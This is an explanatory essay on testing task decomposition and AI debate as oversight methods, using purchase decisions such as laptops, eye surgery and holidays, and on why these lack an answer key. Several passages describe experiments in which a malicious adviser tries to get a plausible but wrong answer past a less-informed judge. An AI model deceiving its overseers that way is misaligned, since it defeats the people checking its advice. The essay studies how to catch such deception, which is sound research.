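# Purchase choices as test questions for task decomposition, and what can count as the right answer

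## Why purchase questions appear in decomposition research and why they lack an answer key

Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into small subquestions and giving each one to a person or AI system that sees only a little of the whole. It is one of several related proposals for supervising AI. If AI systems give advice that no human can check in full, people might still be able to check it in pieces.

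Decomposition researchers often explain their ideas with a personal decision, usually one that costs money. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagined two AI systems arguing over where someone should go on vacation. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by Ought, a nonprofit research lab that tested decomposition on human participants, opened with a choice between glasses and laser eye surgery. These examples are appealing because the person asking knows less than the advisers, and the advisers may care more about being picked than about the person. But to test whether a procedure gives right answers, an experimenter must already know them, and it is unclear where the right answer to "Should I buy this?" would come from.

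### Factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an overview of the project, starts with a thought experiment. A person can answer some questions in 15 minutes at a computer. Suppose they could also delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom has 15 minutes and can delegate in the same way. The question is which problems this arrangement could solve and which it couldn't. In the working version that Ought described in 2018, each participant gets a workspace with one question, where they can take notes, reply, or pose subquestions. Each subquestion goes to another participant, who sees only what is included in it.

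Factored evaluation also splits a question into subquestions, but it uses them to compare two proposed answers. A judge, who knows less than the advisers, asks the subquestions to decide which answer is better. Ought's progress update of October 2019 illustrates the difference with a toy task. Participants had to list all the nouns in a sentence under the older scheme, whereas in factored evaluation they decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same request. Ought switched in March 2019, partly because checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and partly because building answers from scratch required enormous trees of subquestions.

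Debate uses one human judge instead of dividing the work among several. Two AI systems, or people playing them, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim holds, a debater with a false answer loses because the opponent can always point out the flaw, and the judge needs to follow only one line of argument instead of every possible one.

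All of these procedures end with somebody accepting an answer, but that doesn't make the answer right. To measure whether it is, an experimenter needs ground truth, an answer key obtained independently of the procedure under test. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers want to use debate on problems that have no other source of truth, since if they had one they would train AI systems on it directly. But without such a source, they can't tell whether debate worked. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting in domains where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. A judge who had seen the key would pick the right answer however badly the advisers argued.

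### Selling Bob a book, or finding him one

In its 2019 talk, Ought called a task closed if anyone can easily check whether it has succeeded. Winning a game of Go is closed because the players can count the territory. Convincing Bob to buy a book is also closed because anyone can check whether he paid for it. In an open-ended task, working out what success means is part of the work. Finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended because success depends on what he most needs help with and what kinds of help he would prefer.

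Both book tasks can end in the same sale. When Bob pays and takes the book home, the closed task is finished, but the open-ended one has barely begun. Shops have vast records of what people bought, which provide a good answer key for the seller's question, but they apply to Bob's only if we assume that people buy what is good for them.

Ought gave two reasons for not waiting to see how Bob gets on. Outcomes can take many years to appear, and even then they can be hard to interpret. The first reason seems weaker for purchases than for the cases Ought cared about. When Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, said in the talk that outcomes can take ten years or longer, he was discussing which charitable causes to support, whereas a buyer would notice a bad pair of headphones much sooner.

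The problem of interpretation doesn't shrink in the same way. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) points out that a decision often amounts to a pair of conditional forecasts. "Should we spend $10 million on ads?" breaks down into how much revenue the company will make with the ads and how much without them. Bob's choice has the same form, and only one of the two forecasts can be checked. If he reads the book and feels better, nobody learns what the other book would have done for him, or whether he would have felt better anyway.

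Ought concluded that the asker has to evaluate the process and arguments behind an answer. This is also hard, because people consult advisers for knowledge they lack.

More recently, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a scale from crisp, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues add that people judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus, and make systematic errors on others. A purchase probably involves both kinds of judgment. A buyer can easily tell whether they like the look of a coat, but may misjudge whether they will still be wearing it in three winters. Splitting the question up may not be enough to fix this, because Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols, including debate, can properly combine correlated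 evidence. Five glowing reviews that all draw on one press release would be correlated in this way.

### What Ought tested instead

Ought began with reading comprehension rather than with Bob. It wanted to reproduce the gap in knowledge between judge and advisers while keeping questions that have right and wrong answers, and it could do both by giving the advisers a text and keeping it from the judge.

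In the version that Ought reported in October 2019, a judge had to decide what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, and could ask at most six questions. Two advisers had read everything, one of them honest and the other trying to get a wrong answer accepted. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from, so quotations were the only thing the judge could rely on. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between two new answers from the same advisers, and so on until a judge could choose without asking anything further.

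Stuhlmüller explained to an audience member that the malicious adviser had to write an answer that seems plausible but that anyone who read the entire article would clearly see as wrong. This instruction makes sense only because there is an article to check the answer against. An experimenter who wanted a malicious adviser for "Should I buy this album?" would first have to decide what makes a recommendation wrong, so the lack of an answer key is a problem even before anyone scores an answer.

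Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably even here. Participants did not discover good questioning strategies by playing the game. Skilled people still made mistakes, so Ought planned to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote. One tree of questions had no verdict after more than two months, during which 22 participants worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions.

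The next experiment, Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was smaller and simpler. An adviser read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The adviser had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and that judgment served as ground truth. The adviser then built a small argument for the claim, with subclaims and supporting quotations, and a second adviser added quotations meant to undermine each step. At least four judges saw each step in isolation and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

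Ought analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
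| The claim with quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, so 0.69 is a real but modest gain. The figure is also optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. When it compared three settings, accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.67. The results don't show whether the full argument beat quotations alone. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments for them.

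The list of errors may be the most useful part for purchases. Ought reviewed the 21 arguments that one setting misclassified and attributed eight of the errors partly to the claim itself, because its truth was ambiguous or it was not necessarily false. The advisers had the whole review and wrote claims they felt at least 90% sure about, but the answer key was still uncertain in these cases.

Quotations from a review can't settle the question "Should I buy it?" because the deciding facts are about the reader. Careful readers of an album review should roughly agree on what the reviewer thinks, and if two of them differ, one can point to a quotation. But two readers who agree completely about the review can still be right to make opposite choices, because one loves long ambient records and the other wants something for the gym.

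### What became of the plan to test preferences

After reading comprehension, Ought planned to make its questions more subjective and test "what people ought to do or would like to do, based on their preferences", according to the written version of the 2019 talk. In the talk itself, Stuhlmüller named the eye-surgery question as something to expand to eventually.

Ought seems not to have run the preference experiment. It ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that first supported forecasting and later became an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Ought's published list of its factored cognition work, which runs to September 2022, contains no preference experiment, and none of the titles in the index of its later posts suggests one.

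In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought explained why it had come to prefer building a product. Choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, the team often couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or whether they should have simplified the task further, so the findings looked fragile. Ought moved to forecasting and scientific papers, which both come with their own answer keys. A forecast can be checked when its date arrives. For papers, Ought gave the example "Was this a double-blind study?", which can be broken down until someone only has to say whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo.

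Other work has also often stayed close to texts and records. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in earlier experiments, debates of one or two turns about reading-comprehension questions did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. That paper tested longer debates in which debaters could quote evidence and judges could join in. *FormalJudge* (2026), a system for overseeing AI agents, splits the question of whether an agent kept to its constraints into yes-or-no facts, each of which must be directly observable in the record of the agent's actions.

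It is unclear how far any of this applies to questions without a record. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) warns that subtasks can go wrong when they lose context. Purchase questions seem prone to that failure, since someone who doesn't know who will use the phone can't answer "Is this battery good enough?"

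### Purchase questions against the criteria for a debate task

Irving and Askell list nine criteria for choosing a task on which to test debate with human participants. They call the bias criterion optional and the realism criterion an ideal. The table applies these criteria to purchases, which their list doesn't discuss as test questions.

| Criterion | Do purchase questions meet it? |
| --- | --- |
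| The experimenter knows the true answer | No |
| False answers are plausible | Yes; the second-best camera usually sounds fine |
| Debaters know more than the judge | About the products, yes; about the buyer, no |
| A full proof would not fit within the debate limit | Usually, unless one product is better in every respect |
| The judge can check some facts | Yes for prices, sizes and warranties; no for how much each of them matters |
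| Nothing in a debater's manner gives away a lie | No better or worse than other topics; written transcripts help |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters are available | Partly; purchases are plentiful, but each question belongs to one buyer |
| The task tests known biases (optional) | Yes, if the experimenter picks the choice with a bias in mind |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | Yes |

Purchase questions do well on realism and plausibility but lack the answer key that the measurement depends on. This has the same cause as the mixed verdict about who knows more. In the reading experiments, the experimenter could give the text to the advisers and hide it from the judge. When the buyer is the judge, the answer depends partly on what is in the buyer's head, which the advisers can't read and the experimenter can't write down.

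An experimenter could instead give a description of the buyer to someone else and have that person judge the purchase. This would also ease the shortage of judges, since several people could then judge the same purchase, as Ought's film-review experiment required. But their judgments would depend heavily on the description, which someone has to write.

Irving and Askell expected conflicts of this kind. They wrote that realistic tasks are much harder to arrange than synthetic ones, and suggested starting with synthetic tasks. For debates between specialists, they would accept an answer the field agrees on, which they called only approximate truth but good enough for an informative experiment.

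They also discuss a case of partial truth, based on a study in which researchers sent employers résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves a call back, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name. Purchases allow similar checks, since the right laptop for a given buyer shouldn't depend on the order in which the shop lists the models.

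A check like that catches some bad procedures, but an adviser who recommends the same poor laptop every time will pass it. Scoring the recommendation itself requires a ground truth. The main candidates for purchase questions are the buyer's later satisfaction, the buyer's considered preference, expert tests, and preferences that the experimenter fixes in advance. These can disagree about the same laptop, and then whether the procedure passes depends on which one is used.

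## How a purchase question is broken down and where the buyer's preferences enter

A purchase question can be split into three kinds of pieces. Some are facts about the world, such as how long a laptop's battery lasts, which anyone with the right document can check. Others are facts about the buyer, such as whether they travel a lot, which usually have to come from the buyer. The rest are judgments that combine the two, such as whether a longer battery is worth more to this buyer than a faster processor, and these don't appear in any document.

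In the two best-known examples, most of the checkable questions are not about the buyer's preferences.

### Glasses or laser surgery

In Ought's example, someone who wears glasses is considering laser eye surgery and gets two answers from experts. One answer is no, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. The other is yes, because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The person can't tell which answer is better, so Ought splits the decision into which factors to consider, how the two options compare on them, and what to decide given the comparison.

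Even the question about factors is too hard to check directly. If one expert lists "fraud, mutations" and another lists "appearance, effectiveness", a layperson may not know which list to prefer. Ought therefore goes one level down and asks which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and which the most recent clinical trial mentions. A judge can read the posts and reward the expert whose list matches them better. The answers then help the judges higher up the tree.

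| Question | Kind | Who could check the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? | Fact about the world | Anyone who reads the posts |
| Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention? | Fact about the world | Anyone who reads the trial |
| Which factors should I consider? | Weighing | The buyer, with help from the posts and the trial |
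| How do glasses and surgery compare on those factors? | Mostly facts about the world, with some about the buyer's eyes and habits | A specialist who has examined the buyer |
| Given the comparison, what should I decide? | Weighing | The buyer |

Ought says the ideal answer takes into account the person's preferences and how they weigh different kinds of reasons, but none of its example subquestions is about either. The preferences enter only through the word "I". This works at the top of the tree, where the person asking knows who "I" is. But a new judge further down who is asked "What decision should I make?" doesn't know the person and has to guess their preferences, perhaps by imagining a typical patient.

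The expert's advice against surgery has the same gap. A doctor could confirm the complication rate, but whether it "outweighs" the benefits depends on the patient.

### Alaska or Bali

The holiday example includes more about the buyer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell drew part of the tree of possible debates about where someone should go on vacation, with Alaska, Bali and Ohio as the candidates and about twenty statements below them. Most of the statements fit one of the three kinds:

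| Kind | Statements in the tree |
| --- | --- |
| Fact about the world | "Bali's much warmer"; "The flight takes longer"; "It's January"; "Medication can help with jet lag" |
| Fact about the buyer | "You prefer hot to cold"; "You hate jet lag"; "You don't have a passport"; "This hasn't worked for you in the past" |
| Weighing | "It's too hot"; "That costs too much"; "Insignificant compared to trip length"; "There are no larger considerations" |

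Here the buyer is also the judge and will notice at once if a debater invents a preference, which is an advantage over handing the pieces to strangers. The example also assumes that the AI assistant already knows the buyer's values, so the debaters can bring up a preference when it matters.

One possible debate shows how the kinds depend on each other. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that Bali is way too hot, and the second replies that the buyer would rather be too hot than too cold. The first then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the second points out that it's January. This fact about the calendar decides the debate for Bali only because of the earlier statement about the buyer. If the buyer wanted to see snow, the same fact would be an argument for Alaska.

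The statements that weigh considerations against each other are the hardest to check. To confirm "There are no larger considerations", a judge would need to know all the considerations and roughly how much each one matters, which is more or less the original question. In debate, the opponent has the job of naming a larger consideration. A lone helper given "There are no larger considerations" as a subquestion could do very little with it.

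Irving and colleagues argued that a debate of two statements can find the best holiday destination. If Alice, who speaks first, names any other destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice has to name the best. The argument works only if the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, which means the buyer's preferences must be settled and one destination must be best. In practice, many destinations may suit the buyer.

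### Writing the weighing down as a sum

A common way to make a weighing explicit is to score each product on each attribute, give each attribute a weight that says how much it matters to the buyer, and add up the results:

U = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

U is the product's total value to this buyer, s₁ is its score on the first attribute, and w₁ is that attribute's weight. In the example below, scores run from 0 to 10, and each buyer's weights add up to 1. The traveller gives battery 0.5, speed 0.2 and lightness 0.3, while the video editor gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

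| Laptop | Battery | Speed | Lightness | Total for the traveller | Total for the video editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The traveller's total for laptop A, for instance, is 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.9. The traveller should buy A and the editor should buy B, although both use the same scores.

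This suits decomposition well because it splits the question into nine subquestions about laptops, three about the buyer, and a sum that anyone can check. The buyer's preferences, which were implicit in the word "I", are now explicit in those three subquestions.

Laptop C is a dominated option, meaning that another product equals or beats it on every attribute and beats it on at least one. A beats C on all three attributes, so A is the better choice for every buyer who values any of them. An experimenter who knows nothing about the buyer can therefore mark C as a wrong answer. Dominance doesn't help with the choice between A and B, and it depends on which attributes are listed. If we add price and C costs half as much as A, A no longer dominates C.

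The scores in the table depend partly on the buyer's preferences, not only on the laptop. A battery life of 16 hours is a fact, but somebody decided that it deserves a 9. For a traveller who takes ten-hour flights, going from 6 hours to 11 matters a lot, while going from 16 to 21 hardly matters. A helper who fills in the scores without knowing the buyer therefore has to guess at some of those preferences.

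### How easily the answer flips

Suppose a buyer gives lightness a weight of 0.2 and splits the remaining 0.8 between battery and speed. If the battery weight is w, the speed weight is 0.8 − w, and the totals are:

- Laptop A: 9w + 5(0.8 − w) + 8 × 0.2 = 5.6 + 4w
- Laptop B: 5w + 9(0.8 − w) + 5 × 0.2 = 8.2 − 4w

The two laptops tie at 6.9 when the battery weight w is 0.325. At 0.30, B wins by 7.0 to 6.8, and at 0.35, A wins by the same margin. Few people could say whether their battery weight is 0.30 or 0.35. A buyer who says battery life is "about a third" of the decision would get laptop A if we use exactly one third and laptop B if we round to 0.3.

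This is awkward for an experimenter who wants to mark answers right or wrong, because the mark would depend on the second decimal of a number that the buyer can't supply. But when the options are this close, the buyer loses little by choosing the wrong one. Decision researchers measure this loss as regret, the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one. A buyer with a battery weight of 0.30 who ends up with A has a regret of 0.2, while the traveller has a regret of 2.1 with B and 3.3 with C. Scoring a procedure by its average regret would probably be fairer than counting its mistakes, but it wouldn't correct for weights that are badly wrong.

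### What a helper misses

Suppose one helper compares the laptops on speed, another on battery life and a third on weight, and none of them knows anything about the buyer. All three can answer correctly and the recommendation can still be wrong.

One reason is that attributes interact. The weighted sum gives a long battery the same value whatever the laptop weighs. But a laptop too heavy to carry will stay on a desk next to a socket, where a long battery adds almost nothing. Neither the battery helper nor the lightness helper can detect this, however careful it is.

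Deal-breakers cause a bigger error. Suppose the video editor's software doesn't run on laptop B. B still scores 7.8 and A 6.1, even though B is useless to the editor. The helper who gave B a 9 for speed was right about the processor, but nobody asked about the software because it wasn't on the list.

Adding compatibility to the list of weighted criteria does not reliably rule out incompatible laptops. Suppose "runs the editor's software" gets a weight of 0.15, A scores 10 on it and B scores 0, and the other weights shrink so that the total stays 1. A now wins by 6.7 to 6.6, but another incompatible laptop that scored 10 on everything else would get 8.5 and beat them both. The weight would have to be more than 0.5 to rule this out in general. Even that works only for yes-or-no requirements. With a budget of $1,000, a laptop at $990 is fine and one at $1,010 is not, but a weighted sum of prices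 has no such cutoff. It is simpler to remove the products that fail a requirement first and then weigh the rest.

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to choose flights, exam schedules and headphones from a person's written description of what they wanted. In one method, the model turned the description into weights, looked at the winning product, and revised the weights. For headphones, the description included a strict budget and several required features. To see how well any weighted sum could do, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the product with the highest score was among the 15 headphones, out of 77, that the person had ranked. This happened 5.5% of the time with the strict requirements and 24.4% of the time without them. The weight-based method also chose much better headphones when the requirements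 were dropped. The random weights could be negative, so many of them favoured short battery life, and the percentages mean little on their own. But the increase is what one would expect if strict requirements are hard to express as weights.

A helper also can't tell a deal-breaker from a wish. If the helper sees only "wants a blue one," it doesn't know whether green would do. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping assistants, gives its simulated shoppers a maximum budget along with softer preferences, for which the shopper has a less satisfying second choice.

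Finally, a helper doesn't know the buyer's history. If asked whether medication can help with jet lag, a helper would look up the studies and correctly say yes. But one of the statements in Irving and Askell's tree is that medication hasn't worked for this person in the past, so that answer would be of no use to them.

### Passing the buyer's profile down the tree

One remedy is to attach a description of the buyer to every subquestion, though this has several drawbacks. With that description, the helper comparing batteries would see that the editor works at a desk, and could warn that the software doesn't run on laptop B.

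One problem with including a full description of the buyer in every subquestion is length. Details of someone's budget, software, travel habits and past disappointments would use up most of what a judge in Ought's album-review game was allowed to read. An experimenter could pass down only the details that each subquestion needs, but would have to know in advance which ones to include. For example, nobody would think to mention that a medication had failed until another helper suggested medication.

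A description also leaves things out. Jovine and colleagues gave people the same written descriptions, along with tools for sorting and filtering the products, and asked them to pick what the writer would want. The participants' best picks were very good, but many of their top choices weren't in the writer's own ranking. There were only four human results to compare with, so this is only weak evidence that the same description can fit buyers who want different things.

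The buyer may not have formed preferences yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten of its features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They could then state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. A profile of their preferences written before they got this help would have had gaps.

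Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping test with simulated buyers whose preferences form in this way. Each simulated buyer's target was the last item that a real person had bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the buyer to the target 94.3% of the time when given all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. Giving two other models the buyer's past ratings brought no significant improvement, so a record of past choices doesn't seem to be a good substitute for a profile. The simulated buyers keep every preference once they form it, so real people may be harder to help.

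Carrying all this information also takes time. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Retrieval-Ranking*, describe a search system at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, where they work. One component splits a shopper's request into smaller tasks, such as product searches and web searches, and others carry them out. All of them draw on a shared memory that holds the shopper's history and the results so far. The researchers measured how many of the top five results met the shopper's need:

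| Type of request | Existing search | Split into tasks, with shared memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A specific product | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Several requirements at once | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| An exclusion, such as "not Redmi" | 0.07 | 0.86 |

A full answer took about 15 seconds, against 0.8 seconds for the existing search, and some shoppers left before it arrived.

This is probably the closest thing so far to a decomposition experiment on real purchases, but it doesn't test whether a dishonest adviser can be caught, because all the components are designed to help. Zhai and colleagues hadn't yet tested the components separately, so the shared memory's contribution is unknown. In a two-week live trial, orders per searching shopper rose by 6.5%, excluding requests that shoppers abandoned. As with Bob's book, that figure is more informative for the seller than for the buyer.

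### Learning the weights part by part

A profile can hold the buyer's weights, but people find weights hard to state, so researchers in constructive preference elicitation infer them. A program proposes a custom product, such as a PC, a trip or a room layout, and learns the weights from the buyer's reactions. Early versions showed the buyer the whole product each time, which is a lot to take in for a two-week trip. In *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation*, Dragone, Kumar and colleagues (2017) had the buyer look at one part at a time.

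They assumed that the buyer's true preferences follow a weighted sum. The program doesn't know the weights, so it starts them all at zero and works as follows:

1. It picks a part, such as one day of a trip, and works out the best version of it under its current weights, leaving the other days alone.
2. The buyer improves that part, even slightly, or leaves it as it is.
3. The program compares the buyer's version with its own. If the buyer replaced a museum with a beach, the weight for beaches goes up and the weight for museums goes down.
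4. It moves on to another part, and stops when two full rounds bring no changes.

The parts depend on each other. A buyer might like to alternate museums and beaches from one day to the next, and that preference involves two days. The program assigns each shared feature to only one of the parts and ignores it when choosing the other. Dragone and colleagues accept this limitation of decomposition and order the parts so that the program ignores as few links between them as possible.

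They also show the buyer some context. For a single day, they show the days before and after it. For a budget, which depends on the whole plan, the percentage spent so far is enough. These summaries are shorter than a full profile, and they work here because the buyer judges each part, already knows what they like, and only needs to know about the rest of the product. A helper in factored cognition would also need to know about the buyer.

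Dragone and colleagues proved that the program approaches a local optimum, a product that no change to a single part would improve, provided the buyer's corrections are good enough. A local optimum can still be worse than the best product. Suppose a photographer has a camera and lens of one brand, and another brand's camera and lens would be better but don't fit the old equipment. Replacing only the camera or only the lens makes things worse, so a procedure that changes one part at a time never reaches the better pair.

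The test of the method used 20 random sets of weights for each problem, with a program playing the buyer. On a weekly training plan with 35 time slots, regret was very low after about 50 corrections. For a hotel with 15 rooms to furnish, it fell to about a tenth after around 100. But the method shows one part at a time to spare people effort, and a simulated buyer can't test that because it doesn't get tired. Few real buyers seem likely to correct a hotel plan 100 times.

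A more recent method, described by Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, still uses weights but asks about complete products instead of parts. It shows the buyer two products and asks which is better, on the grounds that comparing is easier than stating weights. The buyer may also say that they are indifferent. The program then looks for the weights that make the buyer's answers most likely, under a standard model in which the chance of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^(U(B) − U(A))). For the laptops above, if we use the totals as they stand, the traveller would choose A over B about 89% of the time. The buyer with a battery weight of 0.30 would choose B about 55% of the time, which is nearly a coin toss. On PC configuration and a routing problem, Defresne and colleagues report better solutions from fewer questions than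 earlier methods. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) applies the same general approach to choosing explanations.

Language models could make this much quicker by reading the buyer's description and supplying the numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined whether one stable set of dollar values could account for the numerical judgments that models produce from such descriptions, and concluded that the judgments are not self-consistent. Such inconsistency would matter most for close calls like the one between laptops A and B, where a model that set the battery weight at 0.30 one time and 0.35 another would recommend different laptops to the same buyer.

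## The case for the buyer's later satisfaction

If nobody can say whether a buyer gives the battery a weight of 0.30 or 0.35, an experimenter could stop asking about weights, let the buyer take one of the laptops home, and ask a few months later whether they are happy with it. People who favour this standard think a purchase is good if it serves the buyer in use, and that only use can show whether it does.

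Using the buyer's later satisfaction as the right answer has some clear advantages. The buyer doesn't have to describe their preferences in advance. If the editing software doesn't run on laptop B, the video editor will find out on the first day, even if nobody had listed compatibility as a criterion. Satisfaction also depends on how well the laptop works, which an adviser can't change by winning a debate with a clever argument.

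### Choosing a product and being content with it

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish an outcome's decision utility, the weight it has in a person's decisions, from its experienced utility, the pleasure or displeasure it brings. In their example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful electric shock. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters. They have the same decision utility but very different experienced utilities.

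Sales records measure decision utility, and so does the rise in orders that JD.com reported for its new search system. By that measure, the toaster that gives shocks is as good a purchase as the other toaster.

Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility. They thought nobody could measure private feelings, and that measuring them was unnecessary because rational people choose what they will enjoy. Kahneman and colleagues reject both reasons. They point out that loudness and warmth are also private experiences, yet people's reports of them vary with the physical stimulus in orderly ways that are similar from person to person.

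One argument against the claim that people choose what they will enjoy comes from an experiment with cold water. In one trial, participants kept a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful, but less so. When the participants had to repeat one of the trials, 69% of the 32 chose the longer one. The longer trial was a dominated option because it included all the pain of the short trial and some more.

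Kahneman and colleagues add that their analysis applies only where someone has already judged, separately, that experience is the right criterion. That judgment is easy to accept for an armchair but much harder to accept for a smoke alarm. A good alarm may give no one any pleasure in ten years, and a defective one would score just as well in a satisfaction survey unless there was a fire. Later satisfaction probably works best as a standard for products that people use often and whose faults they notice.

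### Asking the buyer

A measurement of later satisfaction could go as follows:

1. The experimenter contacts everyone who received advice, including people who bought nothing, because "don't buy it" may have been the right answer.
2. They wait until the buyer has had a fair chance to use the product. A month may do for headphones, while a winter coat needs a winter.
3. They ask how satisfied the buyer is with how the decision turned out, on a scale from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), and decide in advance that 4 and 5 count as satisfied.
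4. They also record whether the buyer returned the product, bought it again, or regrets the choice.

Studies of shopping assistants often skip the waiting. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) used a five-point scale for satisfaction with "the final product you picked", in a survey straight after the shopping task. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked participants after shopping about their satisfaction with the book they had selected and how likely they were to read it. Satisfaction with an unread book is a forecast, which Kahneman and colleagues would call predicted utility. (Psychologists who studied posters and furniture did go back to people some weeks later.)

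Returns are useful evidence of dissatisfaction because sending a product back takes effort, and because they include buyers who ignore surveys. But that effort leads some unhappy buyers to keep the product. The number of returns also depends on the shop's refund process. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, reports an experiment with nearly one million customers in which an AI system offered some of them a partial refund without a return. A shop that adopted this policy could see fewer returns even if its products suited buyers no better.

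Repeat purchases seem like stronger evidence than first purchases, since the buyer already knows the product. The cold-water experiment is a reason for caution, because its participants had also tried both options and most still chose the worse one. Repeat purchases are also hard to collect for products like laptops, since most people won't buy a second one before a study ends.

For the laptops, regret was a number that an experimenter could calculate from the buyer's weights, but in a survey it is a feeling. A buyer who says they should have bought the other laptop is usually guessing about a product they have never used.

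Ratings also depend on memory. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's overall judgment of an episode was close to the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and that its length made almost no difference. In one study, patients undergoing a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. The later rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the peak and the end, and at 0.03 with the duration.

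Suppose this carries over to furniture, and a buyer could rate the comfort of a chair every month, with 0 as neutral and 10 as very pleasant:

| Chair | Monthly ratings over a year | Total | Average of peak and end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 6 every month | 72 | 6 |
| Moody | 4 for ten months, then 9, then 8 | 57 | 8.5 |

A buyer who answers one question at the end of the year would prefer the moody chair, although the plain chair was more comfortable overall. This prediction stretches the evidence, because the experiments involved short episodes that people sat through passively. To reduce the bias, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an experience lasted and how it felt on average. For a chair, the experimenter could ask how often the buyer sits in it and how comfortable it usually is.

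They also define the ideal that such questions approximate, which they call total utility. Under their axioms, it is the sum over time of the value of each moment's feeling. Two of the axioms are that adding a neutral period doesn't change the total and that improving any moment never lowers it. The measure of each moment must already include the effects of everything else in the person's life. A 2024 reassessment, *Back to Kahneman*, argues that it may be hard to find experiences that meet such conditions, including independence from other experiences. A camera is a problem case because how much someone enjoys it depends on where they take it.

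### The laptop the buyer didn't buy

The main objection to this standard is that the experimenter only sees how the chosen product turned out, as with Bob's two books. If the traveller buys laptop A and rates it 4 out of 5, laptop B might have got a 2 or a 5.

Comparing people who took advice with people who didn't doesn't show whether the advice helped, because the two groups differ in other ways. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 million users of the Chinese travel platform Ctrip and found that older and female users were among the most likely to adopt its AI assistant. If older travellers are easier to please, the assistant's users would report happier holidays even if its advice were useless.

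The standard reply is to assign buyers at random. A coin flip decides whether each buyer follows the pick of, say, factored evaluation or a single adviser. Because the assignment doesn't depend on anything about the buyers, the two groups should be about equally fussy and have similar needs. If one group is more satisfied than chance can explain, the procedure is responsible. This comparison doesn't require knowing what Bob would have thought of the other book, because similar buyers in the other group read it.

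This answers the objection for procedures, but not for individual recommendations. The experimenter learns that factored evaluation left 80% of buyers satisfied and the single adviser 75%, but not which recommendations were wrong. That is a serious loss for decomposition research. Ought learned a lot by going through the 21 arguments that one setting had misclassified. Satisfaction results can't produce such a list, because a dissatisfied buyer may have received the best available advice. An experimenter also can't use the results to tell a malicious adviser which answer to argue for.

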